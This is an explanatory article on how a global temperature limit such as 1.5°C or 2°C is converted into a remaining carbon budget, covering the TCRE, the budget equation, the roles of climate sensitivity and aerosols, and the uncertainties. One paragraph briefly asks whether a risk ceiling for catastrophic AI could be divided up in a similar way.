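# Translating a global temperature limit into a remaining carbon budget

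## Temperature limits and the idea of a carbon budget

A remaining carbon budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that humanity can emit from a stated date while keeping global warming below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, from the start of 2026, the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, and at that rate would use up the budget in just over three years.

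Governments negotiated the temperature limits under the UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC, and adopted them in the Paris Agreement in December 2015. The agreement, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), aims to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Calculating a carbon budget from these aims requires choosing a number for "well below" and a probability of meeting each limit, because the agreement specifies neither. "Pre-industrial" also needs a definition. Climate scientists use the average of 1850–1900 as a stand-in because those are the earliest years with observations from enough of the globe, as Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Summary for Policymakers*. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming reached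 1.37°C above that baseline in 2025.

A global temperature limit is hard to apply to a single country, because the warming there comes from everybody's emissions. A government can't tell from its own temperature records whether it has kept within a share of the 1.5°C. Researchers can work out how many hundredths of a degree a country has contributed, but they have to start from that country's emissions. Tonnes of CO2 can be counted where they are emitted and then added up. Because warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 ever emitted (climate scientists call the ratio between the two the TCRE), a limit on warming implies a limit on total CO2 emissions.

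The Paris Agreement does not assign countries shares of the allowed warming or emissions. Each party writes its own pledge, a "nationally determined contribution", and submits a new one every five years. But wherever the negotiators needed something to compare or divide, they used emissions. Countries that choose to meet their pledges jointly must report the emission level allocated to each member. The conference also checked the first round of pledges against the temperature goal and found that they would lead to emissions of 55 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, compared with 40 on a 2°C path.

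Those last two figures are yearly flows, whereas a carbon budget is a stock. Two countries with the same emissions in 2030 may have emitted very different amounts in the years before, and how much CO2 warms the planet depends mostly on the total emitted over all years.

### Definitions and units

The standard definition of a carbon budget comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines the budget as the largest cumulative total of net global CO2 emissions from human activity that would limit warming to a given level with a given probability, taking into account other human influences on the climate. The total carbon budget counts emissions from pre-industrial times, while the remaining carbon budget counts them from a recent date.

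In the IPCC's 2021 report, Allan and colleagues estimate that humanity emitted 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, give or take 240 billion. The same report's central estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5°C at the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes, as Rogelj (2021) reports in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*. The total budget was therefore about 2,900 billion tonnes, and the world had used more than four fifths of it before 2020.

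Rogelj introduces the remaining budget as the total minus past emissions. This explains the idea correctly but would be a poor way to calculate the number today, because the uncertainty in historical emissions alone (240 billion tonnes) is nearly twice the 130 billion tonnes now left. *A new approach for understanding the remaining carbon budget* (Rogelj and Forster, 2019) reports that budgets modelled from pre-industrial times also vary more from study to study, because errors build up over the long period that the models have to simulate. Estimators therefore start from the warming of the most recent decade and calculate how much more CO2 can be emitted before warming reaches the limit.

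In the definition, "net" means emissions minus removals. A removal is a human activity that takes CO2 out of the air and stores it durably, for example by planting a forest or by capturing the gas with machines and burying it. CO2 that oceans and wild forests absorb unaided does not count. Apart from forestry, removals are still small. The Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, estimates in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that the newer methods together offset less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's yearly fossil emissions.

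The world reaches net zero CO2 when human removals equal human emissions. The running total then stops growing, and the IPCC defines the budget as covering everything emitted up to that point. So the "three years" above is a measure of size and not really a deadline. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over T years, the total emitted would be the area of a triangle, ½ × 42 × T. Setting this equal to 130 billion tonnes gives T ≈ 6.2 years. The budget would then last until early 2032, provided that the decline began at the start of 2026 and emissions stayed at net zero afterwards.

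Net zero CO2 differs from net zero greenhouse gases, although people often call both "net zero". The Paris Agreement refers to a balance between sources and sinks of all greenhouse gases in the second half of this century. Allan and colleagues distinguish the two by their effects. Net zero CO2 is needed to stop CO2 from raising the temperature further. If the world reached and maintained net zero for all greenhouse gases, using the usual 100-year method of comparing gases, the temperature would peak and then decline. A carbon budget counts only CO2, but methane and other influences affect its size because they use up part of the permitted warming. How much they use up depends on how far people cut them.

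Carbon budgets are usually given in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon dioxide, or GtCO2. Research on the carbon cycle often uses gigatonnes of carbon, or GtC, which leaves out the weight of the oxygen. A carbon atom has a mass of about 12 units and a CO2 molecule about 44, so 1 GtC corresponds to 3.664 GtCO2, and the 130 GtCO2 budget equals 35 GtC. Confusing the two units produces an error of nearly a factor of four. The mistake is easy to make because the same ratio of warming to emissions can appear as 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 in one place and 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC in another.

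A third unit, the GtCO2e, converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect. Forster and colleagues find that the world emitted 56.8 billion tonnes on this measure in 2024. Dividing the carbon budget by this larger figure would understate how long the budget will last, because the budget already accounts for the other gases.

### Other meanings of "carbon budget"

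In the Global Carbon Project's yearly report, the *Global Carbon Budget*, "budget" means an account of where CO2 comes from and where it goes. For 2026, the project's researchers project 38.2 GtCO2 from fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 GtCO2 from changes in land use such as deforestation, for a record total of 43.3 GtCO2. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, the land took up 22% of human emissions over the past decade and the ocean 27%. Most of the rest stayed in the air. These accounts don't depend on a temperature limit, but the two senses of "budget" can be confused because the researchers publish an estimate of the remaining carbon budget alongside them.

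Governments and companies also use "carbon budget" to mean an emissions allowance. IEEE's *Carbon budget*, a reference page from the engineers' association, describes an allowance for a country, sector, company or facility over a compliance period. When a government writes such an allowance into law, it becomes a legal cap, which the legislature can later loosen. The remaining carbon budget, by contrast, is an estimate of a physical quantity, and legislation cannot change how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes.

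A government can set its emissions cap by claiming a share of the global remaining carbon budget, but it first has to decide how large its share is. The IPCC notes that any such split depends strongly on equity and other value judgements, and countries have long argued about it. A cap chosen for other reasons, such as what the country's industry could manage, may have no particular relation to 1.5°C or 2°C.

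Rogelj and Forster also warn against confusing carbon budgets with the total CO2 emissions in a scenario between two fixed dates, such as 2016 and 2100. Modellers often calculate these totals, and readers have sometimes mistaken them for carbon budgets. But such a total runs to the end of the century whether or not the scenario has reached net zero by then, and it need not match any temperature limit.

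### Who estimates the budget and who chooses the limit

The IPCC assesses published research and does no experiments of its own. Scientists from many countries review the research and present their conclusions in large assessment reports. A cycle takes six to eight years, according to IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026). Carbon budgets first appeared in the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5), in 2013. The Paris conference then invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C (SR1.5), which came out in 2018 and introduced the method that estimators still use. The Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) followed from 2021 to 2023. In June 2026, Forster and colleagues expected the seventh in about two years.

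IPCC reports are infrequent for a quantity that shrinks by some 40 GtCO2 a year. The AR6 volume with the 500 GtCO2 estimate covers research accepted for publication by the end of January 2021, and between 2020 and 2025 the world emitted about 250 GtCO2, half of that budget. To provide updates between reports, an international group of scientists, several of them also IPCC authors, started the Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC) in 2023. Every year they rerun the main AR6 calculations with new data. They do not adopt fundamentally different methods between IPCC reports, so their figures remain comparable with AR6 but also rest on most of its assumptions. The estimate of 130 GtCO2 comes from their fourth edition.

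The Global Carbon Project is the other regular source of estimates. It put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 170 GtCO2 from January 2026, about one year's emissions more than the IGCC group's figure for the same date. Its November 2026 edition gives 150 GtCO2, again for a 50% chance of staying within the limit. These differences are small compared with the total budget of nearly 3,000 GtCO2 but large compared with what remains. Even so, all three estimates imply that the remaining budget would be used up within about four years at the present rate of emissions.

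Better estimates cannot settle which carbon budget the world should use, because the choice also depends on value judgements. Rogelj points out that there are at least two: how much warming to avoid, and how likely the world should be to avoid it. A budget that gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C also gives an even chance of exceeding it, so someone who finds that risk unacceptable needs a smaller budget. Governments or the public have to choose the limit and the odds before scientists can calculate the corresponding budget in tonnes.

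People could make a similar choice about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by setting a risk ceiling, the highest probability of a specified catastrophe that a society judges tolerable over a stated period. To use an invented figure, the ceiling might be a one-in-a-million chance per year that AI systems cause the deaths of more than a billion people. Like a temperature limit, it would apply to the world as a whole and would not specify an amount for any single developer or government. Could it be turned into a budget and divided among them, as a temperature limit can be turned into tonnes of CO2?

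## Why warming follows the total amount of CO2 emitted

The warming from CO2 rises almost in a straight line with the total emitted. Climate scientists first showed in 2009 that it depends little on how fast the emissions come or how much CO2 is already in the air. This wasn't obvious, because the gas has less effect per tonne as it builds up, land and ocean absorb about half of what people emit, and the ocean takes centuries to warm fully. Any of these could have made the rate of emissions or the existing CO2 matter more.

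### The 2009 papers

Before then, climate targets usually specified either the concentration at which CO2 in the air should stabilise or emissions in a particular year. Three papers in *Nature* shifted attention to the running total of CO2 emissions.

One team combined a simple climate model with a simple carbon cycle model and ran them many times with different settings, using observations and more complex models to rule out implausible ones. The team tested a wide range of emission pathways and found that peak warming depended very little on when the emissions occurred or how high they rose in any one year. Emitting a total of one trillion tonnes of carbon (about 3,670 GtCO2) most likely led to peak CO2-induced warming of 2°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.3–3.9°C. The team estimated that humanity had already emitted about half of that amount. By the end of 2025, cumulative emissions had reached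 about 720 billion tonnes of carbon.

Damon Matthews and colleagues found in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (2009) that, over decades to centuries, the ratio of warming to total CO2 emissions barely depends on how much CO2 is in the air or how quickly that amount is changing. From observations, they estimated the ratio at 1.0–2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon (5th to 95th percentile), and climate models produced similar values for the 21st century. They couldn't rule out higher values because nobody knew exactly how much aerosols had cooled the planet or how much CO2 had come from land use.

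Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated an early carbon budget in the modern sense, the amount of CO2 the world could emit and still have a good chance of staying below 2°C. They used MAGICC, an emulator (a simple, fast climate model tuned to match more complex ones). The Potsdam Institute's *On the way to phasing out emissions* describes their main pathway, in which the world emits 1,000 GtCO2 over the first half of this century and almost nothing afterwards. That would have held the risk of exceeding 2°C to 25%.

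### How the straight line arises

CO2 warms the planet by absorbing some of the heat that the surface radiates towards space. Climate scientists measure this effect as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The air already blocks nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths where CO2 absorbs most strongly, so extra CO2 acts mainly at nearby wavelengths, where it absorbs more weakly. Forcing therefore grows with the logarithm of the concentration, which means that every doubling adds about the same amount.

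The CO2 concentration was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation. Forster and colleagues report 425.6 ppm for 2025, which is 15.6 ppm more than in 2019. Because forcing rises with the logarithm of concentration, the first 130 ppm of increase, up to 2019, produced 55% of the forcing from a full doubling. The other 45% would take a further 150 ppm, so each of those added ppm would produce almost 30% less forcing than each of the first 130. If nothing else changed, a graph of warming against total emissions would start to flatten.

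Two changes in the ocean keep the line relating warming to total CO2 emissions nearly straight. The first is that the ocean absorbs a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. Because most of the CO2 that enters seawater reacts to form dissolved salts, seawater can hold about a hundred times more than the gas's solubility alone would allow, according to the IPCC's *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*. But the water's capacity for this reaction shrinks as it takes in more CO2. Warmer water also dissolves less gas, and a warm surface layer mixes less readily with the cold water beneath it.

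The second change is that the ocean draws heat down from the surface less effectively, so a given amount of forcing warms the surface more. *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) summarises the balance as one between less forcing per tonne of CO2 and less efficient ocean uptake of heat and carbon. Forests and soils also absorb a lot of CO2, but the IPCC finds that they don't seem to matter much for keeping warming proportional to total emissions.

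A similar balance explains why the warming from a tonne of CO2 lasts. Modellers tested this by adding 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air all at once, in models ranging from very simple to very complex. The temperature rose by about 0.20 ± 0.12°C within twenty years and then fell only slightly over the next thousand years, yet by then only about a quarter of the added carbon was still in the air. The ocean had absorbed about 59% and the land 16%.

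Surface temperature can stay high long after CO2 is emitted because the ocean warms slowly. At first, the cold ocean absorbs much of the extra heat and holds the surface temperature down. Over the following centuries, atmospheric CO2 declines, which weakens the forcing and tends to cool the surface. The ocean also warms and takes up less heat, which tends to warm the surface. These two effects nearly cancel.

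They cancel so well partly because the same ocean currents carry both heat and carbon. In the Southern Ocean, deep water that has been out of contact with the atmosphere for centuries comes to the surface cold and with little human-made CO2 in it. It absorbs large amounts of heat and CO2 before sinking again further north. In simulations in which CO2 rises by 1% a year, the Southern Ocean accounts for about 40% of the heat and 44% of the carbon that the world's oceans absorb.

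The match isn't guaranteed, because chemistry limits how much CO2 seawater can take up, while nothing comparable stops surface water from warming along with the air. The IPCC says the proportionality results from chemical processes unique to carbon and physical processes that carbon and heat share, any of which could change enough to end it. The proportionality holds in models and observations over a certain range, but it isn't a law of physics such as the conservation of energy.

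Within that range, the date of an emission matters little. A tonne of CO2 emitted in 1990 and a tonne emitted in 2020 will have caused about the same warming by 2050. Very recent emissions are an exception, because the full effect of a tonne takes about a decade to appear. A tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, because CO2 stays in the air long enough for winds to spread it around the globe.

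Warming varies from place to place, with the Arctic, for instance, warming faster than the tropics. But *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* notes that in climate models each region's warming is also roughly proportional to the world's total emissions. Researchers have used this to estimate how much climate damage one country's past emissions have done elsewhere.

### The TCRE and its uncertainty

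The slope of the line is the TCRE, short for transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions. Climate scientists calculate it from two other quantities. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment when CO2 has doubled, in a model experiment that raises the concentration by 1% a year. At that rate, doubling takes 70 years. The airborne fraction is the share of all the CO2 emitted so far that is still in the air. The formula is:

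TCRE = TCR × airborne fraction ÷ C₀

Here C₀ is the amount of carbon in the pre-industrial atmosphere, about 590 GtC. Dividing by it converts warming per doubling into warming per tonne. To double the CO2 in the air, people have to add another 590 GtC. If 54% of emissions stay in the air, that takes 590 ÷ 0.54, or about 1,090 GtC of emissions. With a TCR of 1.8°C, the warming is 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC, or 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, which is the IPCC's central estimate of the TCRE. The 1.8°C is the middle of the IPCC's range for the TCR, and 54% is the airborne fraction that makes the TCR and TCRE estimates agree.

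The slope fits the historical record fairly well. Humanity emitted about 2,180 GtCO2 between 1850 and the end of 2014, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 gives 0.98°C of warming. The IPCC's estimate of human-induced warming for 2010–2019, the decade centred on the end of 2014, is 1.07°C. The two figures are close because the other human influences, some warming and some cooling, had nearly cancelled out by then.

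CO2 emissions alone no longer account well for the current rate of warming. At 42 GtCO2 a year, CO2 should warm the world by 0.19°C per decade, but Forster and colleagues find that human-induced warming is rising by 0.27°C per decade. They attribute the high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weakening cooling from aerosols.

The formula can give too low a TCRE when emissions fall quickly. James Hansen and colleagues applied it to the year 2100 in *Young People's Burden* (2016) and found a TCRE of 1.54°C per 1,000 GtC with constant emissions, but 1.25°C if emissions fell by 6% a year. They used the same TCR of 1.89°C in each case, so the whole difference comes from the airborne fraction, which drops as the ocean and land go on absorbing CO2. The formula includes this drop but leaves out the delayed warming that would offset most of its effect, so the difference is not good evidence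 that the timing of emissions matters.

The IPCC gives the TCRE a *likely* range (at least 66% probability) of 1.0–2.3°C per 1,000 GtC, or 0.27–0.63°C per 1,000 GtCO2. When calculating budgets, it treats this range as the middle two thirds of a bell curve, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that the true value is higher and a one-in-six chance that it is lower. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C used a wider range with the same midpoint, 0.8–2.5°C per 1,000 GtC.

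According to Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, the IPCC's experts arrived at this range by judging the TCR from several kinds of evidence and the airborne fraction from the latest generation of climate models, leaving out some models they considered extreme. The IPCC was less confident in its range than Matthews and colleagues were in the first estimate. In 2009 Matthews and colleagues gave 1.0–2.1°C as a 90% range, while in 2021 the IPCC gave a slightly wider range a probability of only about two thirds.

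Historical observations suggest that the central estimate is about right. In *An integrated approach to quantifying uncertainties in the remaining carbon budget*, Matthews, Tokarska and colleagues used observations to constrain the TCRE and found a median of 0.44°C per 1,000 GtCO2. Another group compared human-induced warming with emissions of all warming and cooling agents, expressed as the amount of CO2 that would have the same effect on forcing. Its best estimate was 0.40°C, with a 90% range of 0.26–0.78°C. The range extends further above the best estimate than below it because past aerosol cooling may have been strong, in which case the planet responds more to CO2 than it appears to.

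Jiang and colleagues find a higher average value than the IPCC and a smaller spread. They fitted a straight line to warming and total CO2 emissions in each of 37 climate models, then gave more weight to the models that best matched observed temperatures. Their method replaces expert judgement with a procedure that others can check. They describe the IPCC's range as a 90% interval, which makes the IPCC's estimate look more precise than it is. Correcting this would widen the gap in precision between the two estimates.

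A more serious problem is that the temperatures in their analysis include the effects of methane, aerosols and everything else in the scenarios. The slope of total warming against CO2 will be steeper than the TCRE whenever these other influences add to the warming. This probably explains at least part of their higher value, so that value isn't good evidence that CO2 itself warms the planet more than the IPCC thought. Their observations also cover only 2016–2024, and natural swings in temperature can have a large effect over such a short period.

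The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body that coordinates climate research, is reassessing the TCRE more broadly to produce a new estimate in time for the next IPCC report, according to its *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop* (2025). (ZEC is the zero emissions commitment, any further warming or cooling after emissions reach zero.) WCRP (2025) recommends an experiment in which models emit a constant 10 GtC a year, reaching 1,000 GtC after a century. This is closer to what the TCRE is meant to describe than the older experiment, in which modellers set the CO2 concentration and then work out what emissions would have caused it. The concentration in the older experiment also rises faster than it does in reality.

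### Climate sensitivity and the Earth's energy imbalance

Public debate about how strongly the climate responds to CO2 usually focuses on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of CO2. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a *likely* range of 2.5–4.0°C. The *likely* range for the transient climate response (TCR), the warming at the time CO2 doubles, is 1.4–2.2°C. The TCR is lower because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point.

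Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would warm if the CO2 concentration doubled and stayed there for many centuries. The concentration won't stay there if people stop emitting, because the ocean and land will draw it down. Climate sensitivity also doesn't include how many tonnes of CO2 it takes to double the concentration. So it affects a carbon budget only indirectly, through the transient climate response (TCR).

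A simple model of the Earth's energy balance shows how much of a change carries over. Writing ECS for climate sensitivity (the E is for "equilibrium"):

1 ÷ TCR = 1 ÷ ECS + k

The term k represents how well the ocean draws heat away from the surface. A TCR of 1.8°C and a sensitivity of 3°C imply that k is 0.22 per °C. If the sensitivity is instead 4.5°C and k is the same, the TCR is 2.25°C. A 50% higher sensitivity raises the TCR by only 25% because the ocean delays a larger share of the warming when sensitivity is higher.

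If the airborne fraction stays the same, the TCRE also rises by 25%, from 0.45 to 0.56°C per 1,000 GtCO2, which is still inside the IPCC's *likely* range. A budget is roughly the warming that CO2 can still cause within the limit, divided by the TCRE, so it would shrink by a fifth. The 1.5°C budget would fall from today's 130 GtCO2 to about 104 GtCO2.

Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C. They think that aerosols had been hiding more of the warming from greenhouse gases than the IPCC estimated, and that cleaner air has begun to expose it, especially since new limits on the sulphur in ships' fuel took effect in 2020. Many other climate scientists accept that warming has sped up, but estimate a much smaller effect from the shipping rules and consider such a high sensitivity unlikely given the evidence from past climates and from studies of clouds.

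Much of the argument concerns the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* estimates an average imbalance of 0.50 watts per square metre for 1971–2006 and 0.79 for 2006–2018, with the ocean taking up 91% of the heat. Forster and colleagues find that the imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995. A planet that is gaining heat faster has more warming to come if forcing stays where it is, so the increase could be evidence of high climate sensitivity, depending on the forcing.

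The relation is N = F − λT. N is the imbalance, F is the forcing from all human influences combined, T is the warming so far and λ is the extra energy that the planet sends to space for each degree of warming. Climate sensitivity is the forcing from a doubling of CO2 (about 4 watts per square metre) divided by λ. The TCR is roughly that same 4 watts multiplied by T ÷ F, the warming so far per unit of forcing. The following cases use round numbers for illustration, with 1.4°C of warming so far:

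| Forcing F (W/m²) | Imbalance N (W/m²) | Climate sensitivity | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.1°C | 1.9°C |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.3°C | 2.2°C |

Raising only the energy imbalance, as in the second row, increases climate sensitivity but doesn't change the TCR, so the TCRE and the carbon budget don't change either. In the third row, aerosols cancel another half a watt per square metre of forcing, as they would if Hansen and colleagues are right that aerosol cooling is stronger than the IPCC estimates. The same observed warming must have come from less forcing, so climate sensitivity and the TCR are both higher. The strength of aerosol cooling therefore matters more for a carbon budget than the energy imbalance does. It is also among the hardest quantities in climate science to measure, and Matthews and colleagues cited it in 2009 as a reason they couldn't rule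 out a higher ratio of warming to emissions.

More climate modelling may not settle the question. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Li and Cummins that combined 31 models and estimated a sensitivity of 3.3°C, with a 95% range of 3.18–3.44°C. At face value, that range excludes 4.5°C. But the method estimates the value the models have in common, so the range would be just as narrow if they all shared an error, for example in how clouds respond to warming. Direct measurements of how clouds and sunlight change as the air gets cleaner would be better evidence.

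If Hansen and colleagues are right, the budget would shrink by more than the fall from 130 to 104 GtCO2. Stronger aerosol cooling also means more warming as countries clean up their air, and that warming would use up part of the remaining margin below 1.5°C.

### Where the straight line fails

The line curves when total emissions become very large. The fall in forcing per tonne and the changes in the ocean eventually stop offsetting each other, so the slope at 5,000 GtC may differ from the slope at 1,000 GtC. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) finds that the approximation is also worse if the TCR is small compared with climate sensitivity. Much of the warming then arrives late, and the warming by a given date depends more on when the CO2 was emitted. If climate sensitivity is as high as Hansen and colleagues propose, this effect would be somewhat stronger,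 so the carbon budget would be a little less reliable as well as smaller.

For the limits in the Paris Agreement, the error from assuming a straight line is modest. Modellers have compared the method of the 2018 special report, which assumes a straight line and estimates each part of the budget separately, with simulations in which the parts of the climate system interact. The 2018 method gave more cautious budgets, smaller by 50 GtCO2 (10%) for 1.5°C and by 260 GtCO2 (17%) for 2°C. The IPCC notes that some researchers have since proposed a correction for curvature.

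Rapid removal of CO2 is another case. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* simulates a 200-year period in which emissions decline steadily to zero and then become equally large removals, bringing the total back to where it started. The cooling per tonne removed need not equal the warming per tonne emitted, because the ocean is still responding to the earlier emissions when the removals begin. A budget treats a tonne removed as cancelling a tonne emitted, which is a good approximation for small amounts but a worse one for large, fast removals.

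The straight line also assumes that the ocean and land keep responding much as they do now. The main Atlantic overturning current, which carries heat and carbon into the deep ocean, will very likely weaken this century, and the IPCC expects this to reduce the ocean's uptake of both. Stronger winds over the Southern Ocean may partly compensate by bringing more deep water to the surface. If warming reduced exchange between the surface and the deep ocean more than models project, the timing of emissions would matter more. Thawing permafrost could release extra carbon that most of the models behind the TCRE don't include, so researchers subtract a separate allowance for it from the budget. The IPCC has medium confidence in its remaining budgets for this century but very low confidence in applying them beyond 2100.

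An abrupt shift in the climate would undermine the idea of a budget more than any of these. *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026) describes a simple model in which the climate can tip into a state about 10°C hotter than today's and stay there. Near such a threshold, the next hundred billion tonnes could cause far more warming than the previous hundred billion, so the harm from a given tonne would depend on how much had already been emitted. A model this simple can show that such a state is physically conceivable, but not how likely it is. The danger arises mainly with high emissions, well above the totals that would keep warming near 1.5°C or 2°C.

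## The budget equation and the warming that has already happened

To calculate a budget from the TCRE, researchers also need to know how much warming is left before the limit, and how much of that warming will come from other gases and aerosols. *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, 2019) sets out an equation that combines these quantities. By then, published budgets for the same limits differed widely because researchers had measured temperature in different ways and made different assumptions about the other gases. They often didn't report enough detail to explain the differences. The equation keeps each quantity separate, so readers can see which one causes two estimates to differ. The IPCC adopted it in 2021, and Forster and colleagues still use it.

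### The terms of the equation

Budget = (T_lim − T_hist − T_nonCO2 − T_ZEC) ÷ TCRE − E_fb − E_recent

| Term | Meaning | For 1.5°C | For 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_lim | The temperature limit | 1.5°C | 2°C |
| T_hist | Human-induced warming to date, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24°C | 1.24°C |
| T_nonCO2 | Further warming from methane, aerosols and other non-CO2 influences | 0.10°C | about 0.18°C |
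| T_ZEC | Warming from past CO2 that arrives after emissions reach net zero | 0 | 0 |
| TCRE | Warming per 1,000 GtCO2 | 0.45°C | 0.45°C |
| E_fb | Allowance for permafrost thaw and other feedbacks that the TCRE leaves out | 7 GtCO2 | about 20 GtCO2 |
| E_recent | CO2 emitted between the middle and the end of 2016–2025 | 213 GtCO2 | 213 GtCO2 |

The terms inside the brackets are temperatures, and dividing by the TCRE converts the result into tonnes. The last two terms are already in tonnes.

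E_recent corrects for a mismatch of dates. An average over 2016–2025 best represents the middle of that decade, the start of 2021, so the division gives how much CO2 the world could emit from then on. Subtracting E_recent, the 213 GtCO2 emitted between then and the end of 2025, gives the amount left now.

Rogelj and Forster's team judged that, of the terms they had to estimate, scientists understood warming to date best and the feedbacks worst. Even so, a small error in warming to date has a large effect on the 1.5°C budget, because so little warming is left before the limit.

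### The central estimates for 1.5°C and 2°C

For 1.5°C, the warming left for CO2 is:

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0 = 0.16°C

Dividing by the TCRE gives the amount of CO2 that would cause this warming, counted from the middle of the decade:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 GtCO2

Subtracting recent emissions and the allowance for feedbacks gives the budget from the start of 2026:

356 − 213 − 7 = 136 GtCO2

The published figure is 130 GtCO2. The difference comes from rounding, because Forster and colleagues round their budgets to the nearest 10 GtCO2 and also round the temperatures they print. If the non-CO2 term were 0.103°C before rounding, for example, the same calculation would give 129 GtCO2.

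The world had thus used 60% of the 356 GtCO2 in the five years to the end of 2025. The remaining 130 GtCO2 would cause just under 0.06°C of warming, much less than the 0.13°C gap between human-induced warming in 2025 (1.37°C) and the limit. Most of the difference is the equation's allowance for future non-CO2 warming, and the rest is warming that had already happened by the end of 2025.

This also explains why the budget would run out before warming reaches 1.5°C. At the present rate of emissions, the world would use it up by early 2029, while human-induced warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

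The published budget for 2°C is 1,050 GtCO2, and working backwards gives two of the values in the table. The allowance for feedbacks grows with further warming, so if it is 7 GtCO2 for the 0.26°C between the decade average and 1.5°C, it should be about 20 GtCO2 for the 0.76°C to 2°C. Adding this and the 213 GtCO2 of recent emissions back to the budget gives 1,283 GtCO2, which would cause 0.58°C of warming. That leaves 0.18°C of the 0.76°C for the non-CO2 influences, close to the 0.2°C that Rogelj and colleagues used in their example for 2°C, although they counted from an earlier decade.

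The non-CO2 term is larger for 2°C because the scenarios behind it allow more warming from other gases. As a result, raising the limit from 1.5°C to 2°C adds only 920 GtCO2 to the published budget, rather than the 1,111 GtCO2 that half a degree would allow at 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2.

### What a hundredth of a degree is worth

Changing any of the temperatures in the brackets by 0.01°C changes the budget by 0.01 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 22 GtCO2, which is roughly half a year of global emissions. This amount is the same for every limit, but it is a much larger share of the budget for a lower limit. The table uses budgets from Forster and colleagues for an even chance of staying below each limit.

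| Limit | Budget from 2026 (GtCO2) | Years at 42 GtCO2 a year | Share of budget that 0.01°C is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 | 3 | 17% |
| 1.6°C | 320 | 8 | 7% |
| 1.7°C | 500 | 12 | 4% |
| 1.8°C | 680 | 16 | 3% |
| 1.9°C | 860 | 20 | 3% |
| 2°C | 1,050 | 25 | 2% |

An error of 0.06°C in warming to date would wipe out the 1.5°C budget or double it, and would change the 2°C budget by about an eighth. That error is small compared with the uncertainty of ±0.13°C in the observed global temperature for 2025 alone.

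The range for human-induced warming is wider still, from 1.0°C to 1.5°C for the 2016–2025 average. Putting 1.0°C into the equation and changing nothing else gives a budget of about 670 GtCO2, while 1.5°C gives a negative budget, meaning the world would already have emitted too much. The probabilities that Forster and colleagues attach to their main budgets cover only the uncertainty in the TCRE, not the uncertainty in warming to date.

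The TCRE also affects the remaining budget more than simple division would suggest. A climate sensitivity of 4.5°C would imply a 25% higher TCRE. Dividing the budget by 1.25 gives 104 GtCO2, but the full equation gives only about 60, because it also applies the higher TCRE to the 213 GtCO2 of recent emissions. Those emissions then use up more of the warming that was left in the middle of the decade. The two answers imply levels of warming at the end of 2025 that differ by about 0.02°C, which is too small a difference to measure.

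The 130 GtCO2 figure is therefore a poor basis for fine distinctions. The difference between a 1.5°C budget that lasts three years and one that lasts four is only 0.02°C of warming. The 2°C budget can support more detailed planning, at least as far as errors in past warming are concerned.

### Human-induced and observed warming

T_hist includes only the warming that people have caused. Measured temperatures also reflect volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun and the climate's own fluctuations. The best known of these fluctuations is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that raises the global temperature for a year or so.

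Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 1.51°C warmer than 1850–1900, 0.15°C more than the human-induced warming. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, a web page with the IGCC group's results from the previous year, attributes the gap to El Niño and unusually warm water in the North Atlantic. In 2022, the observed temperature was 0.06°C below the human-induced level.

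These swings would make a budget based on single-year observations too unstable to use. Between 2022 and 2024, natural variation alone shifted the observed temperature by 0.21°C relative to the human-induced trend. By the 0.01°C rule, that shift is equivalent to about 470 GtCO2, or eleven years of emissions. If the 1.5°C budget were calculated from each year's observed temperature, it would have run out in 2024 and might have become positive again after the next cool year.

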